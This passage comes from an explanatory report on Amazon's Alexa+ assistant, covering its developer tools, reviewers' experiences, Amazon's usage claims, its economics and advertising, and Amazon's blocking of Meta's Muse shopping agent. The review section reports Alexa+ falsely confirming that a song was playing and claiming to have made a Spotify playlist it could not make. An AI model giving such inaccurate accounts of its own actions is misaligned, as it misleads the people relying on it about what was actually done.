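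Amazon has since put more emphasis on direct connections. Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) announced three software development kits (SDKs), one for APIs, one for websites, and one for other companies' AI agents. By November 2026, Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* listed three options, none of them for websites. Amazon may still use website navigation without offering a kit for it, but a company that wants to work with Alexa+ now has to supply an interface or a description of its devices.

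### New tools for developers in 2026

Developers for Alexa+ no longer have to write intents and sample phrases. According to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), they describe what a service can do through simple APIs, and the language models handle the many ways people might ask for it. Customers don't need to know the service's name, because Alexa+ can suggest it when it seems relevant.

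Amazon announced a larger set of tools on 23 July 2026 (*Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences*, 2026). One is a toolkit for makers of smart home devices, who can upload a product's documentation or describe its functions in ordinary language. The toolkit then generates most of the product's connection to Alexa+. In Amazon's example of a washing machine with 30 cycles, a customer says that a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but the label allows only cold water. Alexa+ can then choose a cold enzyme wash with an extra rinse and a low spin. Bosch, Whirlpool and iRobot were among the first companies to use the toolkit.

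Amazon also adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants find and use outside tools. A company that has already built an MCP server for another assistant can reuse it with Alexa+. According to Amazon's documentation, Alexa+ keeps a list of the tools on that server, selects one when a request needs it, and passes the result back to the customer. If the company changes a tool, it must resubmit the connection before customers get the new version.

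Amazon still uses its own fixed interfaces alongside MCP. In July, it offered ready-made designs for six kinds of service. Five, including restaurant reservations, used the fixed interfaces, and only ride booking used MCP. Amazon recommended the fixed interfaces to partners that needed the shortest possible delay, which makes sense for a spoken request to book a table.

In July, Amazon also introduced Amazon Wallet, which lets customers pay partners with a card already saved in their Amazon account. Fandango, Priceline and Taskrabbit planned to use it before the end of the year. Customers can browse add-ons, the successors to skills, in an Alexa+ Store, but in November Amazon still allowed only selected partners to build them.

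## How well has Alexa+ worked, and how much is it used?

Most reviewers found Alexa+ far better to talk to than the original Alexa, but several had trouble with everyday jobs such as cancelling an alarm or playing a song. Amazon reports that customers use it more than twice as much as the old assistant. This evidence is limited because each review describes one home, and Amazon's figures come from its own data, with few of the terms defined.

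Four reviews are detailed enough to compare, three of them from Early Access. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, described a few weeks with an eight-inch Echo Show and called the article a first impression, not a formal review. Kevin Roose of The New York Times had used Alexa for more than a decade when he bought an Echo Show 8 and tried the new version. The Star also ran his review as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025). In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), Dan Wroclawski described using Alexa+ from October 2025, mainly on a four-year-old Echo Show 15 in his kitchen.

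David Pogue tested Alexa+ in summer 2026, after its general release, by giving it 135 tasks on an 11-inch Echo Show that Amazon had lent him. It got about half of them right, he reported in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, on his Substack newsletter. He based many of the tasks on an Amazon marketing page, "50+ things to try with Alexa+", so the score mostly shows how well the advertised features worked for him, not how often Alexa+ fails in everyday use, such as setting timers and checking the weather.

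### Conversation

All four testers had good things to report about conversation. Roose liked the more realistic voices and being able to ask follow-up questions without the wake word. Del Rey found the exchanges mostly fluid, although Alexa+ sometimes stopped listening when he paused, and he had to say its name again. Wroclawski talked with it at length about protein powder and the freezing point of carbon dioxide. (He was worried about a delivery of SodaStream canisters sitting out in the cold.)

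Alexa+ also understood young children well. The old Alexa had regularly misunderstood Wroclawski's five-year-old son, who pauses, repeats words and says "um". Alexa+ understood almost everything he asked, and when he asked how airplanes are made, it showed him pictures and videos. A Tom's Guide reviewer who had used it for about three months reported that it understood a four-year-old with a speech delay. Two families are a small sample, but one would expect a language model to handle imperfect wording.

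Alexa+ was less dependable on facts. It gave Wroclawski the wrong day for a snowstorm. Roose asked it to find the box grater recommended by Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, and add it to his Amazon cart. It named an OXO grater, but Wirecutter's pick was a Cuisipro. Roose caught the mistake before ordering.

Alexa+ gave Pogue a useful train time from Bridgeport to New York and a correct count of cases in a disease outbreak. But when he asked how to see his command history, it directed him to buttons that do not exist in the Alexa app. Amazon makes that app, so it should have been able to prevent the error by giving the model accurate instructions.

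### Timers, alarms and music

The original Alexa did these jobs best, so people notice when the new one gets them wrong. Roose used a single sentence to set three kitchen timers on Alexa+, for 15, 25 and 45 minutes. But when he told it to cancel an alarm, as he had told the old Alexa hundreds of times, it didn't respond, and he decided to go back to the original.

Some users also report that Alexa+ gets the date or time of reminders wrong, according to BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*. The article praises being able to correct a reminder by saying "change that to" and a new time, but advises checking the result in the app.

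The problem with music was more confusing. Unless Del Rey named the device in front of him, Alexa+ told him that Spotify was playing when it was not. An Amazon spokesperson suggested changing the default speaker in the Alexa app, but he gave up trying after about ten minutes.

A year later, Pogue asked for "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck. Alexa+ played a Wes Montgomery track, then one by Gerry Mulligan. After 23 seconds of silence, it told him the song should be playing. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that Alexa+ was treating his paid Spotify account as a free one, which does not allow requests for individual songs. Removing and re-adding the account solved the problem. He also asked for a playlist of Broadway opening numbers. Alexa+ can make custom playlists only on Amazon Music, but it claimed to have made one on Spotify and played the finale of *Company*.

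When the old Alexa could not do something, it usually said it wasn't sure how to help. That frustrated people, but they knew the request had failed. Alexa+ has a fluent reply for nearly everything, and it can say it is playing a song when it is not. The team's early rule of "no dead ends" may have made this worse, because a clear admission of failure is sometimes the most useful answer.

### Smart-home control

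Smart-home control was perhaps Wroclawski's favourite improvement. He could say "turn on the light over the sink" without remembering the light's exact name, and when he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ switched on the extractor fan. He could also control the lights, thermostat and blinds with a single sentence. When he asked for the backyard lights to come on if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, Alexa+ created a routine that ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. In the old app he would have had to build it from menus and checkboxes.

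Alexa+ worked less well in other homes. The Verge's reviewer, who used it for several months of Early Access, could not rely on it to control a fan and a coffee machine, according to Siegler's *Grading Alexa+ on a Curve*. In Pogue's test, it could read the temperature from his Ecobee thermostats but not change it. The Alexa app identified his Sonos speaker as a light. Alexa+ announced visitors at his Ring doorbell and showed them on the screen, but when he asked for video of a delivery, it said he needed a subscription he already had.

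In most of these cases Alexa+ seems to have understood the request but failed to connect to the device or account. Wroclawski had the same problem with a motorised kitchen curtain, which Alexa+ did not recognise for weeks although he had added it to the app. Then it suddenly did, and simple commands worked. Faults like these probably explain why some households are delighted with Alexa+ while others cannot use it to adjust the heating, and a better language model would not necessarily fix them.

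### Bookings and other errands

Alexa+ ordered an Uber without difficulty for Del Rey and Pogue. When Wroclawski tried, it got his home address and destination wrong, but it gave the correct home address when he asked for it afterwards. It did find him a local Italian restaurant and book a table through OpenTable.

Alexa+ could not book the sushi restaurant Del Rey wanted because the restaurant did not use OpenTable, Amazon's only reservation partner at the time. It offered him the phone number instead. Alexa+ also helped him find the cheapest tickets to a soccer match, but the conversation took four minutes, and he doubted that it was better than searching on a phone.

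The choice of services has grown since then. In late 2025, Wroclawski found Grubhub listed as coming soon, and by the following summer Pogue could use it. But when he tried to order from a Thai restaurant, Alexa+ asked whether he wanted Grubhub or Uber Eats and kept repeating the question after he answered. In another test, he asked for an emergency plumber. When he said "ASAP", one of the four answers offered on the screen, Alexa+ replied that it was Alexa, not Shaq.

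Alexa+ did better with calendars. Pogue called its calendar features "rock-solid" after Alexa+ moved a board meeting from Tuesday to Friday on request. Wroclawski had it add an event for the first and third Tuesdays of every month. A GeekWire reporter photographed a street poster for a makers' market, sent the picture to Alexa+ through the app, and got a calendar entry with a reminder.

### Complaints, and what Amazon did about them

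People often complained in 2025 that Alexa+ was slow. The Verge's reviewer sometimes waited as long as 15 seconds, according to Siegler. A writer for The Street, quoted by Tom's Guide, found Alexa+ slower and more easily confused than the old Alexa. It once answered a question about the weather by playing a Pitbull song.

Rausch conceded to Roose that Alexa+ had been slow, taking more than 30 seconds to play a song in an early internal demonstration, a delay he called "excruciating". Early versions could also answer a request for a ten-minute timer with a 500-word essay on the history of kitchen timers. Amazon's solution was the routing system, and customers who still want shorter replies can choose the Brief style. Pogue's long list of faults from 2026 does not include slow answers, which suggests that Amazon made progress, though he published no timings.

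Some people disliked the new assistant's manner. Del Rey asked it to speak more slowly so that he could take notes, but for several minutes it got his requests to slow down or speed up backwards. Later it became "snippy" when he questioned its advice to unplug his Echo. Panay told him that Amazon was "testing a few of the boundaries" of how much personality an assistant should have. When the reviewer for Engadget's *Alexa+ preview* asked what to consider in a review, Alexa+ suggested its own natural voice, emotional intelligence and humour. The voice is easier to change, as Amazon offers eight, including a less robotic version of the original, which Wroclawski went back to after his wife objected to a peppier one.

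The automatic upgrades of January 2026 also left some Prime members feeling blindsided, according to Gadget Review's *Alexa+ Just Launched for Everyone in the U.S*. Other customers complained about sales prompts. The journalist Casey Newton found that his Echo Show 5 "constantly invites you to spend money with Amazon", Futurism reported.

Advertised features were often missing. In 2025, Roose wanted Alexa+ to greet him with a motivational speech and "Eye of the Tiger" when he entered a room, but Amazon had not yet turned on presence detection. In summer 2026, Pogue tried four times on different days to get the podcast episode that Amazon promised in its list, without success. Alexa+ also could not create a personalised song or send a text message, although Amazon had been saying since February 2025 that Alexa+ would text a plan to a friend. Amazon told Pogue that texting was coming soon.

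Wroclawski was harshest about the Alexa app, which he called "hot garbage". Amazon had promised a new version along with Alexa+, but he found the smart-home controls buggy and the design slow and clunky compared with the apps from Apple, Google and Samsung. He much preferred the new control panel on the Echo Show.

Amazon's replies changed little over the year. Panay told Del Rey in July 2025 that feedback was "overwhelmingly positive", and Rausch told Roose soon afterwards, "We've got some edges to sand." In 2026, Amazon's engineers reviewed Pogue's history with his permission. The company then said his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having", but that it had begun fixing several of the bugs he reported.

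A comparison of the 2025 reviews with Pogue's suggests that Amazon has made Alexa+ faster and improved its choice of partners. In mid-2026, Alexa+ still gave false confirmations and had faulty links to accounts and devices, and Amazon was still advertising features that didn't yet work. Amazon planned a set of upgrades from November, which may have fixed some of these problems.

Some reviewers were less critical. TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access* reported "frustrating bugs" but judged that the assistant generally lived up to Panay's demonstration. T3's *I’ve been using Alexa+ for two weeks*, written soon after Alexa+ reached Britain, was also favourable. Siegler, who had read about a dozen reviews by September 2025, thought they were too generous because they called Alexa+ an upgrade but described something that sounded like a downgrade. He had a point about alarms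 and music. But the conversational improvements that reviewers praised were real, and they may matter more than an occasional wrong song to a family whose five-year-old can now make himself understood.

### Amazon's usage figures

Amazon published its main claim in the February launch announcement, and Rausch gave more detail at about the same time. Figures for Canada and Fire TV followed in the summer. Rijo (2026) reported the Fire TV figures in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*.

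| Date | Where | Use of Alexa+ compared with the original Alexa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2026** | US | More than twice as many interactions | Amazon |
| **February 2026** | US | 2–3 times the conversations, 3 times the purchases, 5 times the recipe requests | Gadget Review |
| **June 2026** | Canada | Twice the engagement, 60% more use of smart-home features, 5 times the recipe requests | Amazon |
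| **August 2026** | US Fire TV | Nearly twice the volume of conversation | Rijo |

Several outlets repeated these numbers, but this doesn't make them better established, because they all come from Amazon's internal data. The fivefold rise in recipe use appears again in Amazon's March interview with Modern Retail (2026). EMARKETER's *Early Alexa+ use shows agentic voice drives sales* took the figure for purchases from Modern Retail.

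Amazon does not define an "interaction". If it counts each thing a person says, failures raise the total. Pogue spoke to his Echo five times trying to hear "Take Five" and never heard it, but with a working assistant he would have spoken once. Follow-Up Mode also encourages people to keep talking. But some improvements lower the count. Wroclawski now sets the lights, thermostat and blinds with one command instead of three. The number of requests that Alexa+ completed at the first attempt would better measure how well it works.

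The comparison may also be between different groups of people. Many Early Access users had asked to join, and they were probably keener on Alexa than the average Echo owner. If enthusiasts make 20 requests a day and everyone else makes 10, comparing enthusiasts on Alexa+ with everyone else on the original Alexa would show twice as much use, even if the new software had changed nobody's habits. Amazon's wording suggests that it compared the same customers before and after the upgrade, which would avoid this problem, but the company does not say so explicitly.

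Some of the increase in use may be due to novelty. Rausch said that weekly use had kept growing, whereas people usually lose interest in a new gadget, according to Gadget Review. If that trend lasted, novelty cannot explain all of the increase. There is also a little independent support, since Wroclawski wrote that he had begun talking to his Echo speakers much more often. People probably do use Alexa+ more than the old assistant, but the figures are too loosely defined to show how much more.

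Amazon reported that in Canada total engagement doubled while use of smart-home features rose by 60%. If it measured both in the same way, the smart home's share of all use fell by about a fifth. Recipe requests grew fivefold, but Amazon did not say how common they were before, so the number may still be small. The Amazon interviewee told Modern Retail about finding broccoli and beef in the fridge and asking for ideas, which Alexa+ adapted to a low-carbohydrate diet. The original Alexa handled that sort of open question badly, so a large increase in recipe requests is plausible.

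Purchases tripled while conversations rose two- to threefold, so purchases per conversation rose by half at most and may not have risen at all. EMARKETER concluded that the technology itself was driving sales, but purchases may also have risen because keen Amazon shoppers were among the first to try Alexa+.

Fire TV users chose Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+, according to Rijo. This may be because the suggestions were better or because Alexa+ offered fewer alternatives.

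Gadget Review reported that few customers go back to the original Alexa, though it gave no percentage. A low rate would be encouraging but would not prove that people are satisfied, because some customers may not know they can switch back, and others may get annoyed and stop talking to their Echo without switching.

### How many people use it?

In its second-quarter results on 30 July 2026, Amazon (2026) gave its latest and vaguest company-wide figure, reporting that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "new Alexa experiences", a phrase it did not define. That looks like enormous growth from the "tens of millions" who had joined Early Access by February.

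Much of that growth may come from a different product. In May, Amazon combined Alexa+ with Rufus, the shopping assistant in its online store, to make Alexa for Shopping. More than 350 million people had used Alexa for Shopping or its predecessor over the previous 12 months, according to CX Dive (2026). *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the annual figure had passed 400 million by October. If "new Alexa experiences" includes shoppers who typed a question in Amazon's store, Amazon could reach hundreds of millions of users without counting anyone who uses an Echo.

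An annual total also includes people who tried the assistant once and never returned. Judging how widely Alexa+ is used in homes would require a weekly or monthly count of the households that speak to it, separate from use of the shopping assistant.

In the same results, Amazon said that US customers who had tried Alexa+ were signing up for Prime at a nearly 25% higher rate. This is a relative increase, so if four in every 100 other customers joined, about five in every 100 who had tried Alexa+ would. Alexa+ may have persuaded some of them to join, especially Echo owners who would otherwise have to pay for it separately. Others may have tried it because they were already thinking about joining Prime.

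## How could Alexa+ make money if Prime members get it free?

Since Prime members pay nothing extra for Alexa+, Amazon has to earn its money back by selling more memberships, goods, advertising and Echo devices. It had similar hopes for the original Alexa, but its devices business lost billions of dollars a year. People talk to the new assistant more, but that raises Amazon's costs because language models need a lot of computing power.

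### The losses on Echo

Amazon generally sold Echo speakers at or below what they cost to make, according to *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024 republished by Kanebridge News. The company planned to profit from what customers did with the speakers after buying them. "We make money when people actually use the device," Limp told the Journal in 2019. But people mostly used free features such as alarms and weather reports. One former senior employee recalled worrying that Amazon had hired 10,000 people and "built a smart timer".

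Internal documents showed that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, or about $5 billion a year. The Journal could not determine the losses for other years. The total covers Kindles, Fire TV Sticks and Ring doorbells as well as Alexa. Kindle and Ring were profitable, though, so the rest of the division probably lost more than $25 billion. Amazon spent over $1 billion developing Astro, a $1,600 home robot.

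Amazon tolerated these losses partly because of an internal measure called "downstream impact", which estimates how much customers spend elsewhere at Amazon after they get a product. The measure made sense for the Kindle, whose owners usually go on to buy e-books, but it was much less reliable for the Echo. If someone bought an Echo and a Fire TV Stick and then joined Prime, the teams behind both devices could claim part of the same membership fee. Former staff said the devices team would also give senior managers the top of the estimated range.

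Andy Jassy, who became chief executive in 2021, often asked device teams to show how they could make a profit without counting downstream impact, and pushed them to find ways to charge for Alexa. Some people working on a paid version doubted that customers who already subscribed to Netflix, Spotify and Prime would want another bill. Including Alexa+ in Prime avoided that problem, but most of the benefit would again appear in other parts of Amazon's business.

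### How many devices can run Alexa+?

In January 2026, Rausch told TechCrunch that Amazon had sold more than 600 million devices and that 97% of those it had ever shipped could support Alexa+. BusinessGhana's *Almost all Amazon devices support Alexa* repeated the figures. Stuff (2026) pointed out that the percentage refers to units, not models. If it applies to all 600 million, about 582 million devices can run Alexa+.

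The 600 million figure is for devices sold, and people break, lose and replace them. But Stuff described the devices as "currently out there", and Jassy used nearly the same words in a shareholder letter quoted in Tom's Guide's *Obnoxious full-screen ads are making the Amazon Echo Show useless*.

Amazon estimated in 2024 that 3.8 million people had older Echos that would not run the new Alexa. If it sold about 18 million devices that were too old, many of them are probably no longer in use. The comparison is rough because the list of excluded devices may have changed and the 18 million may include tablets and televisions.

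The number of people who use Alexa matters more for estimating revenue than the number of devices. eMarketer's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* forecast that 22.7% of the US population would use Alexa in 2026, or about 77 million people in a population of roughly 340 million. Many of them live together, and a family with five Echos needs only one Prime membership.

### What the $19.99 price is for

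Alexa+ by itself cost $239.88 a year, about $100 more than the $139 Prime membership that included it. Prime was also cheaper by the month, starting at $15, according to Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025).

Amazon therefore can't expect much revenue from the separate subscription. GeekWire more convincingly explains the price as a way to make Prime look like good value. The price isn't good evidence of what the assistant is worth to members, since hardly anyone has a reason to pay it.

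### Memberships, purchases and new speakers

People who try Alexa+ join Prime at a nearly 25% higher rate, which is the best evidence that it brings in new members. If that means five in every 100 join instead of four, the extra member would pay $139, or $1.39 for each person who tried Alexa+, and Amazon would still have to pay to deliver that member's parcels.

Prime membership grew by more than 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to CX Dive. But the number of items Amazon delivered the same day or overnight also rose 40% in the first half of the year, and this faster delivery may have attracted far more members than Alexa+ did.

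Keeping existing members could be worth more than finding new ones because Prime already has so many. A household that keeps its calendar, routines and preferences in Alexa+ has an extra reason not to cancel. If it left Prime, its Echos would go back to the original Alexa unless it paid $19.99 a month. Each household that stayed for this reason would bring in another $139 a year. This is plausible, but outsiders have no figures to test it.

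Amazon also hopes people will buy more. It says purchases tripled with Alexa+, but customers may have been buying very little before. In 2024 a spokeswoman told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but declined to say how much or how often they bought. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said Alexa did not bring in meaningful sales.

Amazon keeps only a small part of what customers spend. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $8.7 billion on North American sales of $112.9 billion, a margin of 7.7%. At that rate, if a household goes from buying one $20 pack of batteries a year by voice to buying three, Amazon makes about $3 more in profit. This assumes the household would not have ordered the extra packs on a phone instead.

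Amazon could also make money by selling new speakers. In October 2026 it introduced a range that included an Echo Dot at $99.99 and an Echo Studio at $219.99, or $249.99 with a camera. The Dot's built-in smart-home hub and Wi-Fi extender give people a reason to buy it that has little to do with the assistant. Buyers may need such a reason, because someone whose five-year-old Echo already runs Alexa+ doesn't have to replace it. The prices alone don't show whether Amazon now makes a profit on the hardware.

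### What might a household cost to serve?

Cloud companies charge developers by the token for using language models, and tokens a model generates cost more than tokens it receives. One way to estimate what Alexa+ costs to run is to assume Amazon pays the same prices as these developers.

The estimate starts with how many requests each household makes per day. Alexa had roughly a billion interactions a week in 2018, according to Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?* If 50 million households made them, each made about three a day. Amazon reports that people talk to the new Alexa two to three times as much, so six requests a day is a reasonable low case. The high case is 30 a day, for a talkative family.

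The remaining numbers are also assumptions. The token prices are round figures in the range cloud companies have charged for small and mid-priced models, not quoted prices for the models Amazon uses. Both cases assume that caching lets the software reuse three-quarters of each prompt at a tenth of the normal price.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests a day** | 6 | 30 |
| **Model calls per request** | 2 | 3 |
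| **Tokens read per call** | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| **Tokens written per call** | 50 | 150 |
| **Price per million tokens read** | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| **Price per million tokens written** | $0.40 | $5.00 |
| **Cost per request** | 0.02 cents | 0.81 cents |
| **Cost per household per year** | $0.51 | $88.70 |

In the high case, the model reads 1,500 new tokens and 4,500 cached ones in each call, which together cost as much as 1,950 new tokens, or 0.195 cents. Writing 150 tokens adds 0.075 cents, for a total of 0.27 cents. Each request takes three calls and costs 0.81 cents, so the family's 10,950 requests a year cost about $89. Without caching, they would cost about $222, so caching, which Amazon's engineers developed to make Alexa+ faster, could also save a lot of money.

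Most households probably cost Amazon closer to 51 cents than to $89. Many requests do not need a language model, and Amazon's own models handle most of the rest. Public prices also include the cloud company's profit, which Amazon does not pay when it uses its own models. But the estimate leaves out speech recognition, the synthetic voice, storage and engineers' salaries.

For 50 million households, the low case comes to about $26 million a year, a negligible amount for Amazon. The high case comes to $4.4 billion, not far below the devices business's average annual loss between 2017 and 2021. At a 7.7% margin, a household would cover its cost by buying an extra $7 of goods a year in the low case, or about $1,150 in the high case.

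Alexa+ can therefore be cheap to give away if most people use it much as they used the old Alexa. Customers would be expensive if they held long conversations that needed the better models but bought nothing more from Amazon. Amazon can't charge them extra because Prime includes unlimited use, so its best way to limit costs is to send as many requests as possible to cheaper models.

### Advertising

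Jassy told investors in July 2025 that, as conversations with Alexa+ grew longer, ads could help people discover products and serve "as a lever to drive revenue". 9to5Mac, which reported his remarks, doubted that ads were a good way to attract users. Among other AI companies, the search company Perplexity had begun testing ads and OpenAI was considering them, according to eMarketer's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+*.

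The Echo Show already displays ads on its home screen. Owners can swipe past an ad and stop Amazon from choosing ads based on their interests, but they can't turn ads off, according to Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices*. In Engadget's *Don’t buy an Echo Show (you can have mine)*, an owner complained that a full-screen ad for DeWalt drill bits had replaced a picture of the field near his old house. An Amazon representative told him that advertising had always been part of the Echo Show.

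Consumer Reports found that ads still took over the whole screen with Alexa+ and were "as irrelevant as ever". It thought they were tacky on a service that was about to charge a fee.

Amazon has since put ads into Alexa+ conversations. If someone says "show me mirrorless cameras", the results include a sponsored camera, and the customer can ask about it or say "add it to my cart", according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Amazon automatically enrols companies that already run sponsored ads in its store, so it doesn't have to persuade each one to advertise there.

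Amazon has used the same approach for video. In March it announced that Alexa would become a default outlet for the online video campaigns it manages for advertisers, according to Amazon Ads' *Managed Service OLV ads on Alexa* (2026). A week later, it added sponsored films and programmes to Alexa's answers about what to watch, and customers can rent or buy these titles on an Echo Show, according to Amazon Ads' *Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available* (2026).

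In June, Amazon introduced ads in which customers can complete a purchase. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes someone who asks for dinner ideas and sees an ad for Papa Johns. Alexa+ suggests a large pepperoni pizza based on the person's favourite toppings from earlier conversations, then places the order. The first advertisers also included the musicians Beck, Jill Scott and Omar Courtz, whose fans could choose concert seats and buy tickets on an Echo Show.

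An advertiser should pay more for an ad that ends in a sale than for one that only appears on a kitchen screen. But the original Alexa already let people order from Domino's and Uber by voice, and Popular Science reported that the idea never took off. Alexa+ removes one obstacle by allowing a less rigid conversation about the order, but Amazon still has to persuade people to order by voice.

People will also accept only so many ads. Kanebridge News reported that Amazon limited ads on its smart speakers because they bothered users. A spoken reply has room for only one or two suggestions, so if one is an ad, the listener has less to compare it with than someone looking at a page of search results.

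In the high case above, Amazon would need about $7.40 a month in ad income from a household just to pay for the models, compared with four cents in the low case. Its entire advertising business took in $19.64 billion in the third quarter, up 11% from a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves*). That total does not show how much came from Alexa+, and most of Amazon's ads run elsewhere.

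### Alexa for Shopping

Amazon has published much bigger numbers for Alexa for Shopping, the successor to Rufus in its online store. The tool compares products, shows up to a year of past prices, and can buy a product automatically when its price falls far enough.

In October, Amazon reported an annual total of more than 400 million users and a 570% rise in interactions from a year earlier. According to Constantin, Jassy said US customers who used it spent 50% more per order than those who did not.

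An increase of 570% means 6.7 times as many interactions. People may well have found the assistant more useful, but Amazon also made it much easier to find. Since its launch in May, customers have been able to ask it questions in the main search bar, which they already used to search for products. Anyone who types a full question there may be counted as using the assistant without having chosen to.

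The 50% difference in spending also does not show that the assistant made anyone spend more. People are more likely to ask for advice about a vacuum cleaner than about toothpaste, and vacuum cleaners cost more. Suppose an everyday order comes to $30 and a bigger one to $70. If bigger orders make up three-quarters of orders from the assistant's users but only a quarter of everyone else's, the average order is $60 for the assistant's users and $40 for everyone else. The assistant's users spend 50% more per order, even though the assistant has had no effect.

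Customers who use the assistant may also have higher incomes than other customers or do more of their shopping at Amazon. And if the assistant helped someone combine three small orders into one, their average order would grow while their total spending stayed the same.

The difference was 40% in July, according to CX Dive. The mix of customers and products also changed over the months in which it rose to 50%, so the rise may not be a sign of improvement.

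Jassy made a stronger claim about Rufus in October 2025. He said that people who used it on a shopping trip were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and that Rufus was on course to add more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, according to PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*. The 60% figure has the same weakness, because people who ask Rufus about a product may already be close to buying it. "Incremental" should mean sales that would not have happened otherwise, which is what matters, but in his reported remarks Jassy did not explain how Amazon calculated them.

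A good test would offer the assistant to a random half of customers and compare what the two halves spend over several months, including people who were offered it but never used it. Amazon could easily run this experiment in its own store. If the $10 billion figure came from such an experiment, it is far better evidence of the assistant's value than the 50% figure.

### Why Amazon blocked Meta's Muse

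Amazon wants people to use its own assistant in its store because other companies now offer software that can shop for them. Meta announced one such agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and is meant to handle longer tasks than an ordinary chatbot (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). To buy something, it opens a shop's website in its own browser, asks the user before spending money, and pays with a card number generated for that purchase (PPC Land, 2026).

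Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks later. According to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026), the company had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse altogether. Meta had refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. An agent acting in someone's account could see private information or buy the wrong thing, and a shop has good reason to ask whether a customer is a person or a program. Amazon had made a similar complaint in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity for computer fraud over Comet, a web browser with a shopping agent. It accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked. In March 2026, a court temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop the purchases while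 the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

Jassy has also criticised outside agents. In October 2025, he said they lacked a customer's shopping history and often got prices and delivery dates wrong, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. A year later, he said the experience was "still not great" and that few customers shopped this way. Amazon's own assistant already has customers' purchase histories, addresses and payment details.

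The case for Muse is that customers should be able to choose who shops for them. Meta says that shopping is already the most common use of Muse, Constantin reported. Muse's approval step and single-use card numbers address part of the security complaint, but not the worry about what an agent can see in a customer's account. Perplexity made the same general argument for choice in its own dispute with Amazon. It called agentic shopping "the natural evolution" of Amazon's promise of good products at low prices, delivered fast, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*.

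Advertising gives Amazon another reason to keep such agents out. People who search its store for headphones see sponsored products, which they would miss if they sent Muse instead. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) identified this as the threat, because those ads are a major source of Amazon's profit. The results do not yet clearly show this effect. Ad growth was slow in the third quarter partly because Amazon had moved Prime Day, its annual sale, to June, and Jassy said outside agents had not caused the slowdown. He expected growth to return to the high teens over the holidays.

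Amazon's security concerns are reasonable, but they don't fully explain why it blocks other companies' shopping agents. If the problem is that agents hide what they are, Amazon could require them to identify themselves. Agents lack customers' shopping history partly because Amazon holds it. And if agents are less convenient, customers can find that out for themselves. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature also purchases products from other brands' websites when Amazon does not sell them.

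Jassy said in 2025 that any arrangement with outside agents would need "the right exchange of value", and Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025) reported that he expected partnerships eventually. In October 2026 he still expected to work with outside agents, but thought Alexa for Shopping would be the main agent people used in Amazon's store.

For now, Amazon seems to be keeping more outside shopping agents off its site. It had already told several of OpenAI's web crawlers to stay away, according to eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, although such instructions are not legally binding. It also planned to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Blocking agents protects Amazon's ads, but Amazon could lose customers if people come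 to prefer an agent that can compare every shop.

### Do the benefits cover the cost?

Sceptics object that the doubling in use that Amazon celebrates could be an added cost. Most people with the full version of Alexa+ get it through Prime, and many were members long before it existed. If one of them now talks to Alexa+ for half an hour a day about recipes and baseball, Amazon pays for the computing and receives the same $139. Ars Technica pointed out that the original Alexa was already in millions of homes without making money.

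Amazon argues that Alexa+ can make money through the company's other businesses. Jassy told investors in July 2026 that "everywhere Alexa goes, it drives momentum for the business." Two years earlier, a spokeswoman told the Journal that the opportunity was greater than a balance sheet would show, and that Amazon would keep judging its businesses partly by how they helped others grow.

This closely resembles the downstream impact that Jassy had told device teams to stop relying on, and it has the same weakness. If someone tries Alexa+, likes the faster delivery and joins Prime to watch football, three teams can each claim credit for the new member. The reply could still be right. If the models cost 51 cents a household, Alexa+ would cover that cost by preventing about one Prime cancellation a year for every 270 households, counting the whole fee as gain. At $89 a household, it would have to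 keep nearly two in every three households from leaving, which isn't credible. The sceptics' case therefore depends heavily on how much people use the expensive models.

Jassy is still cutting costs in the division. Herrera reported that Amazon eliminated 250 jobs in devices and services in the last week of October 2026, as it introduced the new Echos.

Investors cannot tell from the segment figures in Amazon's third-quarter results whether Alexa+ pays for itself. Amazon divides its sales into North America, International and its cloud business, and the first two combine Prime fees, Echo sales and advertising with the rest of its retail business.

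## How does Google's Gemini for Home compete with Alexa+?

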